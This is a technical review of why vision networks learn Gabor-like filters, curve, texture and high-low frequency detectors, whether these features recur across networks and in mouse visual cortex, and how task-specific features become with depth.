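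Suppose the augmentations are shifts that wrap around at the border, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above some limit. Then an optimal set of outputs is

$$y_i(x) = \frac{|\hat{x}(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)}$$

rescaled so that the whole vector has length one. Here $\hat{x}(k_i)$ is the strength and phase of frequency $k_i$ in the image, and $g(k_i)$ is its average power. Shifting an image changes the phases of its gratings but not their power, so the alignment loss is zero. Stationarity makes the gratings nearly independent of one another in large images, so dividing by the average power whitens the outputs, and that minimises the uniformity loss. A network can compute all this with one convolutional layer of sinusoidal filters, a squaring function, an average over positions and a final linear layer.

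With harder augmentations, perfect invariance is impossible and the network has to choose its frequencies. When the augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the choice depends on how much the noise disturbs each output relative to how much that output varies between images:

$$\lambda_k \propto \frac{2\sigma^2 g(k) + \sigma^4}{g(k)^2}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, a frequency with power 100 has a disturbance of 0.02, one with power 10 has 0.21, and one with power 1 has 3. The optimal network discards the weakest frequencies and gives the rest roughly equal variance, which Torralba and Weiss call partial whitening.

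They then trained such networks with 256 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels, the same size as AlexNet's. Under most augmentations the filters became sinusoids, or sums of a few sinusoids, with either a squaring or a ReLU activation function. With colour photographs, each filter responded to only one of three channels: grey, red against green, or blue against yellow. These channels are close to the ones that remove the correlations between red, green and blue in natural images. So pairwise statistics may be enough to explain colour contrasts, even though they don't explain localised edge filters.

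The filters became much more localised under the strongest augmentations, which combined flips, nonlinear colour changes, and crops of varying size and shape. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters keep the outputs more stable under these changes. This seems plausible, since enlarging a crop changes every frequency in it, and a localised filter is less affected because it responds to a broader band of frequencies. But their theorems do not cover this case, which is the closest to real Gabor filters.

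Training on labels may have a similar effect. An image of a dog keeps its label when the dog is closer or further to the left, so a classifier also has to tolerate changes of size and position. That would explain why classifiers learn localised filters, but it remains a conjecture.

The theorems also only partly determine individual filters. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs, and many sets of frequencies are optimal when the augmentations are easy. The frequencies the network learned depended on how long it trained. Torralba and Weiss proved that only sinusoidal filters are optimal when the final layer is frozen at a random rotation, but this is a special case.

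### Training on random labels

If the first layer mostly reflects the images, it should do so even when the labels are random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and initial weights with no preferred direction. In this setting, after training on random labels, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights has the same principal directions as that of the inputs.

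The proof uses symmetry. Measure every input along the principal directions of the data, and flip the sign of one coordinate throughout. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after the flip, and so do the initial weights. Flipping the same coordinate in both a filter and its input leaves their dot product unchanged, so every training step is mirrored too. A trained filter and its flipped version are therefore equally likely. For two different coordinates $i$ and $j$, this means

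$$\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = -\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = 0$$

The result doesn't depend on the architecture, the learning rate or the number of labels.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because untrained weights meet the condition trivially. They vary equally in all directions, so any set of perpendicular directions counts as principal. Training makes the variances unequal, but the theorem doesn't predict by how much. In experiments, the weights' variance first rose with the variance of the data and then fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest that strong directions learn faster, but that training limits the very strongest, which keeps them from dominating the rest.

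The alignment also appeared with photographs, which are not Gaussian. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and pooled their 5-by-5 first-layer filters. The main patterns of variation among the filters closely resembled those among image patches, though this was not obvious from single filters. A smaller network trained on real labels showed the same alignment, probably because a patch of a few pixels carries almost no information about the label, so real labels are nearly random relative to the patches the first layer receives.

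In a simple network with 3-by-3 filters, training on random labels sped up later training on other images. Replacing the learned filters with random ones drawn from the same covariance gave the same speedup, within measurement error. The shapes of the individual filters therefore added no measurable benefit beyond that of their covariance.

As with the patch embeddings of vision transformers, this evidence is about the filters as a set rather than individual filters. It shows that a first layer can pick up the pairwise statistics of images without being trained on a useful task, but not that a network trained on random labels learns Gabor filters.

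### The explanation from the task

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the task instead. They formalise Rosa Cao and Yamins's 2024 proposal that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions must be.

Their theorems concern two networks, A and B, built from linear maps followed by a ReLU or by softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In these theorems, subspace-level and unit-level matches compare values before the activation function and must be exact for every image in the task. The linear map in a subspace-level match must also keep different values distinct.

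A unit is "used" if its ReLU makes a difference. This requires that some images push the unit above zero and others below, and that the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. The difficulty of the task for a layer, $m$, is the minimum number of used units a network of that design needs to reach a given loss.

By the first theorem, if two networks have exact subspace-level matches at two adjacent layers, at least $m$ units in the earlier layer have an exact partner in the other network. For example, if the task forces the network to use 60 of that layer's 96 units, at least 60 have an exact partner.

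The argument depends on the bend in the ReLU. If the next layer uses a unit, that layer's values change slope wherever the unit crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt these values, but it can't remove or move the bend. If the two networks' next layers match linearly, B must have a bend in the same place, so it needs a unit that crosses zero for exactly the same inputs. Such a unit is a multiple of A's. In the earlier example, where a layer was rotated by 45 degrees, the bends lie along different lines, so the layers no longer match linearly after the ReLU.

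The second theorem assumes a match only at the last layer, but adds the condition that every layer is minimal, roughly meaning that no unit duplicates what others do. Both networks then express the same final values as weighted sums of the units one layer earlier. For minimal layers, this can be done in only one way, apart from order, scale and a set of exceptional weights with probability zero. So the units in that earlier layer match, and the argument repeats one layer further back, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

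Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If $e$ is the mismatch at the last layer $s$, the share of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r}$$

where $d_r$ is the number of units in layer $r$ and $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for any real network. They matter most for the first layer, which is the furthest from the output. In a network with eight layers and 96 first-layer units, suppose each step back could double the mismatch. For an accuracy of 0.9, the guarantee would then be empty unless $e$ were below about 0.008.

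At most, the theorems explain why two networks agree, not why their shared filters look like Gabors. Images appear in the theorems only as the inputs of the task, so two networks could satisfy every condition and share filters that look nothing like Gabors. Explaining the shape of the filters still requires some account of the images.

### Are real networks minimal, and their tasks hard?

Nobody has measured $m$ for a large vision network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably a sizable fraction of each layer's width. ResNets are fairly narrow given the variety of images in ImageNet, and larger language models keep improving, which suggests that networks use the additional units. This evidence is indirect, and narrowing or pruning a layer until performance drops would be a better test.

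AlexNet's first layer has many pairs of nearly opposite filters, so it doesn't look minimal. The pairs don't strictly break the theory's conditions, because they are not exact opposites, but they are the kind of redundancy that minimality is meant to exclude.

Brown and colleagues found poor unit-level agreement in all but the narrowest networks, which points to the same conclusion. If wide networks have more units than they need, the theory guarantees little about them, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result does suggest that ordinary networks can fall well outside the theory's conditions.

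The best supporting evidence comes from an earlier experiment with AlexNet-like networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A linear map predicted one network's responses from another's quite well before each activation function. The prediction was much worse after the activation function, then recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi take the drops as a sign that the ReLUs are in use. But if the units matched one to one with positive scale factors, the ReLU would preserve the match. So the drops also mean that either the matching is incomplete or some matched units have opposite signs, which the theorem allows.

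Training could also favour the exceptional weights for which zippering fails, since it doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to expect this, but they leave the question open.

For transformers, the theory predicts unit-level matches in the MLP layers but not in the residual stream, so two transformers could match closely without sharing any patch-embedding filters.

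### Changing the images or the task

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can change the images while keeping the task, or the other way round.

Olshausen and Field trained their sparse-coding algorithm separately on three sets of artificial images. They made each image by adding together a few randomly chosen patterns, which were single pixels in the first set, gratings in the second and Gabors in the third. The algorithm recovered the patterns used in each set. It is therefore not inherently biased towards Gabors, and the localised filters it learns from photographs must come from the photographs. Olshausen and Field also found that the principal components of natural scenes look the same when the phases are scrambled, which confirms that principal components are insensitive to edges.

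Torralba and Weiss ran a similar experiment with contrastive learning, using three sets of photographs and six of synthetic images. The synthetic sets were noise with various power spectra and "dead leaves", which are piles of overlapping simple shapes. With plain crops as the augmentation, the filters were sinusoids every time. Their frequencies depended on the images, and the network relied on lower frequencies when the noise's power fell faster with frequency. Both findings fit the explanation from image statistics, because even noise can be stationary.

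But changing the task also changed the filters. On the same photographs, training with stronger augmentations produced localised filters instead of sinusoids. Kihara and colleagues likewise got smoother, more Gabor-like filters from a ResNet-34 by changing only its training target. Both results are evidence against the idea that the images alone determine the filters, though neither requires that hard tasks have few solutions.

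Training on random labels makes it easier to tell the explanations apart, at least for covariance. Two networks trained on different random labels have no task in common, so the contravariance theorems don't apply to them. The alignment that Maennel and colleagues found must therefore come from the images and the way networks train.

Torralba and Weiss varied the images while using plain crops, and varied the augmentations on photographs, but they did not try the strongest augmentations on noise. That would be the most informative experiment on what produces localised filters, because noise with the power spectrum of photographs but random phases has no edges. It would show whether the augmentations are enough to produce localised filters, or whether edges are necessary and the network learns only sinusoids without them.

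Testing contravariance theory requires a different experiment, in which the images and the width of the network stay fixed and only the task gets harder. If the theory is right, unit-level matches should then become more common. The nearest result so far comes from recurrent networks, which process sequences. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar but their weights more different. Since first-layer filters are themselves weights, this result gives some reason to doubt that harder tasks would make them more alike.

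## Do curve, texture and frequency detectors recur in the next layers?

Unlike first-layer weights, the weights in later layers connect one learned unit to another, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier unit responds to. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in InceptionV1, whose first five layers have 1,056 units. They sorted these units into families using feature visualisations, the photographs that activated each unit most, and the weights leading into and out of it.

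| Layer | Units | Filter width | Families that appear or become common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
| 2 (conv2d1) | 64 | 1 | Complex Gabors, more tolerant colour contrasts |
| 3 (conv2d2) | 192 | 3 | Lines, tiny curves and corners, simple textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | 256 | 1, 3 and 5 | Curves, high-low frequency detectors, small circles, triangles |
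| 5 (mixed3b) | 480 | 1, 3 and 5 | Object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, fur, crude heads |

These families are human categories. The researchers suspected that some match real groupings but considered many others just convenient labels, and many units did not fit any family. They spent months studying the curve detectors and only a few minutes on some other units.

### From edges to object boundaries

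InceptionV1's second layer combines the opposite-sign pairs of Gabor filters from the first. A unit that adds the outputs of such a pair responds equally when light and dark are swapped, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$$

Researchers call such a unit a complex Gabor, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to a grating of one orientation whatever its phase. One pair of filters isn't enough for this, because $z$ is zero at some phases. A second pair, shifted by 90 degrees, covers those phases. If a grating of phase $\varphi$ gives the filters $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, the four rectified outputs add up to $|\cos\varphi| + |\sin\varphi|$, which varies only between 1 and 1.41. A standard model of complex cells squares $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ instead, so the sum is exactly 1 at every phase. Learned weights are less even, so real units tolerate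 changes in phase only approximately.

The third layer's 3-by-3 filters can combine these pieces at different positions. About a quarter of the layer's units detect lines by combining edge detectors in a row. Others detect tiny curves by combining edge detectors whose angles gradually turn. These units still respond moderately to an incomplete version of their feature, such as a small curve that runs along a preferred edge.

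By the fourth layer, some units detect the absence of a feature. For example, nearly all the large input weights of a black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour units, so any strong colour suppresses it. Small circle detectors combine early curves, and triangle detectors combine lines. Later layers seem to use the triangle detectors mostly to detect several edges at once, so a family's name may not fully describe what its units do.

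Object boundary detectors appear in the fifth layer. They combine edges, colour contrasts, line endings and changes of texture, and largely ignore which side of the boundary has which colour or texture. The same layer has units that detect fur parting in a particular direction. ImageNet has many dog breeds among its categories, so the fur units are probably a product of the dataset and are less likely to appear in a network trained on street scenes.

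### The weights behind a curve detector

The curve detectors in the fifth layer respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues traced how they depend on the smaller curve detectors one layer earlier. Each connection between an earlier and a later detector is a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc of that orientation, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. A short piece of curve running in the right direction at any point on the arc therefore raises the later detector's activation. When the earlier detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

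The grids simplify the network a little. InceptionV1 computes each of these connections in two steps with a ReLU in between, but the displayed weights are the product of the two steps without the ReLU. Nobody has explained the role of the many smaller weights.

Curve detectors come in sets that cover different orientations, and their weights turn with them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as a symmetry between circuits. For the rotated case it amounts to

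$$W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(R\,\delta) \approx W_{a\to b}(\delta)$$

where $W_{a\to b}(\delta)$ is the weight from early unit $a$ to late unit $b$ at offset $\delta$, $T$ replaces a unit with its rotated copy, and $R$ rotates the offset by the same angle. To illustrate it they chose four curve detectors 90 degrees apart with particularly clean weights, so the typical case is messier. Still, the symmetry is a useful check. Someone could find a curve in one grid of 25 numbers by wishful thinking, but it would be odd for the same reading to work after every rotation.

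### Do the units really respond to curves?

The fifth layer has ten of these curve detectors, and researchers examined unit 379 in the most detail. They sampled a fixed number of photographs from each band of activation, more than 800 in total, and one researcher sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The categories were a curve in the unit's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, an unrelated image, and a curve more than 45 degrees off. The categories separated cleanly by activation, with good curves at the top and badly oriented ones at the bottom, where the ReLU sets the output to zero.

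That sampling scheme gives the unit's rare strong responses as much space as its common weak ones. Across the dataset, the unit is active only about 11% of the time, and usually weakly. Most images that the researcher would have called curves fall in the weak or inactive range. Part of this may be labelling error, since even a small error rate matters when unrelated images are so common. When images are weighted by how strongly they activate the unit, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. This figure is probably too low, because when the researchers traced which earlier units had caused the activation, they found that many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves the labeller had missed.

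Synthetic curves of the right orientation and radius activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. Activations have a long tail, so this is less extreme than it would be for a Gaussian. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

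The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one detector. Its response fell off roughly as a Gaussian, and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. The set has two large gaps in orientation where no unit responds strongly to curves. The tuning is also uneven at a fine scale. These units tolerate large changes of colour and texture, but a barely visible change in a drawn curve can move their response by several standard deviations.

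In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors from scratch by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The artificial units responded to synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations much as the learned ones do, so the algorithm is enough to produce the main behaviour. However, the imitation is approximate, and the test can't rule out that the unexplained small weights in the original do something else on photographs.

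This evidence shows what a few units in one network do. To show that other networks share the circuit as well as the feature, Olah and colleagues wanted to find corresponding units across several layers of several models, connected by the same pattern of weights. For curve detectors, they showed pictures of similar units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, but not the weights.

### High-low frequency detectors

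Researchers did look at the weights in several networks for a stranger family of units, which nobody had set out to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth patterns on the other. A typical photograph that activates one shows a sharp, textured object, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird, in front of a blurred background. Brushed metal beside a shiny screen and the text of a watermark also activate them, so the units don't need an object boundary.

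The researchers tested the units with artificial images that had a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

The strongest weights into these units come from two groups in the previous layer. One group responds to fine textures generally and the other to coarse ones. All the high-low frequency detectors draw on the same two groups, but at different positions. To check that the groups were more than an impression, the researchers factorised the weights:

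$$W_u(\delta, c) \approx s_u(\delta)\,h_c + t_u(\delta)\,l_c, \qquad h_c,\, l_c \ge 0$$

Here $W_u(\delta, c)$ is the weight into detector $u$ from channel $c$ at offset $\delta$. The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ define two weighted groups of channels, which all detectors share. The maps $s_u$ and $t_u$ show where detector $u$ uses each group, and their values can be positive or negative. One group responded to high frequencies at any orientation and the other to low frequencies. The two maps were close to negatives of each other, so where one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

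A version with only two positions, left and right, shows why this works. Let $H$ be the output of the high-frequency group and $L$ that of the low-frequency group:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_{\text{right}} - H_{\text{left}} + L_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{right}}\big)$$

If a fine texture fills the image, $H$ is 1 on both sides, $L$ is 0, and the terms cancel. With fine texture on the right and a smooth pattern on the left, the sum is 2. The reverse arrangement gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A boundary detector in the next layer can add this unit to its mirror image to respond to both arrangements, much as a complex Gabor adds a filter to its negative. InceptionV1 uses high-low frequency detectors this way, and eight of the twenty fifth-layer units most strongly connected to them help to detect boundaries.

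### The same detectors in other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows counterparts from three other architectures at similar relative depths.

| Network | Layer | Relative depth | Weights factorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% | No, but InceptionV3 was |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% | Yes |

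In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the factorisation again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency group with nearly opposite maps. This is better evidence of recurrence than a resemblance between two pictures, because a network could detect the same boundary between textures in other ways, for instance by starting from units that already respond to a texture on one side only. InceptionV1 reduces its channels to a few just before these detectors, which might have made the two groups stand out artificially, but similar groups appear in networks without this bottleneck.

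The comparison shows the most similar single InceptionV1 unit for each detector, but it gives no similarity score and doesn't count how many units in the other networks qualify. It also doesn't report a search of untrained networks or of other layers. A factorisation into two groups always returns two groups, so the informative result is that both have a clear meaning. In InceptionV1, the researchers measured each group's response to different frequencies, but for the other networks they judged the meaning by looking at feature visualisations.

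I would not lean much on the agreement in depth either.

AlexNet has only eight layers with learned weights, so moving one layer changes the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. InceptionV1 also has a few larger high-low frequency detectors one stage deeper, in mixed4a.

Traces of the family also remained when the training images changed. A version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, has candidate detectors for three directions. Curve detectors recur at least as widely, and Olah and colleagues found them in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody knows why, and possible explanations range from wheel spokes and clock markings to a side effect of how the circuit works. Curve detectors in many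 other models have the same quirk, including models trained on Places. This shared quirk is stronger evidence that the same feature recurs than a shared purpose would be, because two networks might both need to detect curves and do it quite differently.

To study symmetry, Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be rotation-invariant. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned recognisable counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors. The rotated copies themselves are not evidence that features recur, because the design guarantees them. The reappearance of curves is more informative, since the design doesn't determine which patterns are learned.

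### Curve detectors without a unit of their own

Lists of units can miss features that a network does have. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the gaps between the curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's activations at one position, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that direction is present. A penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. This is close to what Olshausen and Field did with image patches, except that the input is a layer's activations instead of pixels.

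Some of the resulting directions matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to synthetic curves at several of the orientations that no single unit covered. Gorton also decomposed a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one direction for each curve and a third that responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third direction weakened and the two single-curve directions grew stronger. This suggests that the third direction was partly an artifact of the method and that the unit holds two features in superposition.

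A comparison of single units can therefore miss curve detectors that two networks share. But Gorton presents these results as early examples and doesn't test how typical they are. The autoencoder's settings, such as the penalty, also affect which features it finds. The study doesn't compare networks, so it leaves open whether InceptionV1's missing curve detectors have counterparts in other networks.

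### Texture units in VGG-19 and ResNet-50

The clearest disagreement between early layers concerns texture. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, wanted to know which changes to an image leave a unit's response intact. Ordinary feature visualisation is poor at this. A simple Gabor unit and an imperfect complex one can both yield a single Gabor patch, although the complex unit responds strongly at every phase. So they optimised a whole batch of images $x_i$ at once, maximising

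$$\sum_i y_i + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the unit's activation for each image, and the second favours images that look natural. The third pushes apart the two most similar images in the batch. Using the average distance between images instead would fail for a complex cell, because the best solution would place half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, with none in between. For each unit, they raised $\lambda$ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

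In one early layer of VGG-19, this increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of at least two, and up to a hundred. A network with the same architecture and random weights showed much less tolerance, so training produces this tolerance. Some VGG-19 units were texture detectors. One responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the position of the lines or the orientation of the grid. Others were shape detectors, which respond to a pattern such as a circle only at a particular place but tolerate small deformations and changes of colour.

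To measure the difference, Cadena and colleagues optimised a large texture for each unit and cut it into many crops. They then divided the unit's average response to the crops by its average response to its best images. A texture detector scores high because it responds strongly to any crop. In the early layers of ResNet-50, with receptive fields of similar size, the scores shifted towards zero, and practically no units had crops that resembled their best images. Tolerance to small deformations, by contrast, was strong in both networks.

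Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify it about equally well, so the photographs and labels don't explain the difference. Unlike VGG-19, ResNet-50 has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. But the architectures differ in other ways too, and two networks are too few to isolate the cause.

This result seems to conflict with the high-low frequency detectors of ResNetV2-50, a close relative, whose high-frequency group looks like a general texture detector. The two findings are compatible if the tolerance belongs to combinations of units, because Cadena and colleagues tested single units, while the factorisation finds weighted groups. For example, a pair of Gabors 90 degrees apart in phase can signal a grating at any phase, even though each alone is sensitive to phase. The two architectures might then share a texture feature and differ in whether a single unit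 detects it, but nobody in either study checked this.

### Early and middle layers of vision transformers

All the evidence described so far on curve and high-low frequency detectors comes from convolutional networks. The evidence for vision transformers is much less detailed. In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues applied feature visualisation to vision transformers and found the same broad progression as in convolutional networks, from abstract patterns in early layers to recognisable objects in late ones. This progression could occur whether the two kinds of network share curve detectors or have quite different early patterns.

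A transformer might build such a detector differently, because an arc with a radius of 60 pixels crosses several 16-pixel patches and attention would have to combine the pieces. Transformers have no direct equivalent of InceptionV1's 5-by-5 grids, so researchers looking for the same circuit would first have to decide what counts as the same. The behavioural tests carry over more easily. Researchers could show a transformer the same drawn curves and split-frequency patterns, record its MLP units, and look for orientation tuning.

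### High-low frequency detectors in the brain

Olah and colleagues thought the strongest evidence for universality would be a feature discovered first in an artificial network and later found in an animal. Neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because neuroscientists already believed the visual cortex has them.

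Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to design twenty dissimilar images for each neuron, each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the measured responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

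In many neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, and the other accepted any crop from a certain texture. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the images according to this description, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original twenty images. They responded only 31% as strongly to images with texture across the whole receptive field. In about 77% of neurons, the textured part contained higher frequencies than the fixed part.

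The test for boundaries used outlines of birds from photographs, with the bird and the background filled with different gratings. According to the predictive network, 99.1% of the neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary. For 39.2% the two gratings differed only in frequency, for 21.6% only in orientation, and for the rest in both. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

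Ding and colleagues say that these neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they also said that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, and suggested universal visual representations. Leaving this out of the published abstract seems right, because the match is partial. In InceptionV1, both sides of a high-low frequency detector draw on groups of units that respond to a general range of frequencies, whereas in the mouse the low-frequency side needs a specific pattern in a specific place.

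Recordings from the mice confirmed that the two-part images work, but the preference for boundaries between frequencies comes from the predictive network, which is itself convolutional and might add its own biases. On natural images, the predicted effect of frequency was modest, with a median correlation with the response of 0.09 for frequency in the textured part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

Monkeys may be different. Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a network trained on responses from the monkey primary visual cortex and found the classic simple and complex cells, but no other major kind of invariance. Ding and colleagues leave primates to future work. A closed-loop experiment like theirs, in which the animal sees the designed images, would be a much stronger test than either model alone.

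## Do features become more specific to the task with depth?

Features must become specific to the task somewhere between a classifier's first layer and its last. The first layer's edge filters would be useful for recognising both cats and lorries, but each unit in the last layer stands for one label, and a unit for "tabby cat" is of little use for recognising lorries. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured where this change happens. They called a layer's features general to the extent that a network can use them for a task other than the one they were learned on.

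### Copying layers from one network to another

They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. The network for B classified 62.5% of new images correctly. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A into a new network, froze them so that further training couldn't change them, and trained the remaining layers on B, starting from random weights. If the new network is as accurate as the original B network, A's first $n$ layers are general enough for B.

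As a control, they did the same with layers from the B network itself, retraining the layers above on the same B images. Since the task stays the same, one might expect no loss.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from the B network itself | Copied from the A network | Main cause of the drop from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Broken co-adaptation |
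| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Larger loss | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 | Nearly back to 62.5% | Larger loss | Specificity to A |
| 7 | Nearly back to 62.5% | About 8 points lost | Specificity to A |

The control loses accuracy because training fails to find a good solution, not because information is missing. The B network's original upper layers would restore the full 62.5%. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the failure to co-adaptation. Units in neighbouring layers adjusted to one another while the whole network was learning, and retraining the upper layers can't recover those adjustments once the lower layers are frozen. There is less to recover near the output, where only one or two layers need retraining.

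If $a_B$ is the original network's accuracy, and $a_{BB}$ and $a_{AB}$ are the accuracies with frozen layers from B and A, the control divides the drop in two:

$$a_B - a_{AB} = \underbrace{(a_B - a_{BB})}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{(a_{BB} - a_{AB})}_{\text{specificity to A}}$$

Specificity is the main cause of the drop only at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the whole drop at layers 4 and 5 would also look like specificity, and the features would seem to specialise halfway through the network.

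The subtraction assumes that cutting network A in two does as much damage as cutting network B. This is reasonable for random halves but not guaranteed. The co-adaptation term also depends on how well training works, so it could be smaller in newer networks that are easier to train.

When Yosinski and colleagues kept training the copied layers, the control's drop in accuracy disappeared. The networks that started from A's layers then outperformed the network trained on B alone by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when they kept at least five layers. They also beat the control networks by 1.4 points, even though the controls trained for just as long, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Layers that are too specific to reuse unchanged can therefore still be a good starting point.

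### Dissimilar classes and random filters

Random halves of ImageNet are quite similar. The dataset has 13 kinds of cat, for example, so each half gets about six or seven. To make the tasks less alike, Yosinski and colleagues also split the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. They used ImageNet's hierarchy for most classes and sorted the other 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made classes and strawberries with the natural ones.

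With seven frozen layers, accuracy was 25 points below that of a network trained directly on the target classes, compared with 8 points for random halves. A layer's generality therefore depends on which two tasks are involved. The published results include the self-copy control only for the random halves, so we can't calculate how much of the 25-point drop comes from specificity. But the control lost almost nothing at layer 7, which suggests that most of the drop does.

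Frozen layers from the dissimilar half still performed better than random filters. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers kept their random weights, and was close to chance with three or more. Jarrett and colleagues had found in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in smaller networks on a smaller dataset. The near-chance result may exaggerate the difference, because training with three random layers failed to converge and might have worked better with other settings.

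### Training early layers on a single image

If early features suit almost any task, a network may not need much data to learn them. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) replaced ImageNet with a single unlabelled photograph. They cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured it to produce about 1.28 million training images.

They trained AlexNet on these images with three self-supervised methods, which take their training signal from the images themselves. BiGAN trains the network alongside an image generator. RotNet rotates each image by a multiple of 90 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. DeepCluster groups images by the network's current features and trains the network to predict each image's group.

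They tested each layer with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen layer's activations to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A probe is stricter than the 2014 test because no later layers can process the features further. A low score at layer 1 therefore doesn't mean that its features lack generality.

| Training | Images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
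| Labels | 1.28 million | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster | 1.28 million | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| RotNet | 1.28 million | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| BiGAN | 1.28 million | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
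| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

In the first layer, a network trained on one image beat every network trained on the full dataset, including the one trained with labels. In the second layer, the best single-image network came within a point of the best self-supervised one but was almost five points behind the supervised one. The gap was much larger by layer 5. Some of the supervised network's lead there is weak evidence about how general its features are, because the probe tests it on the same labels it learned.

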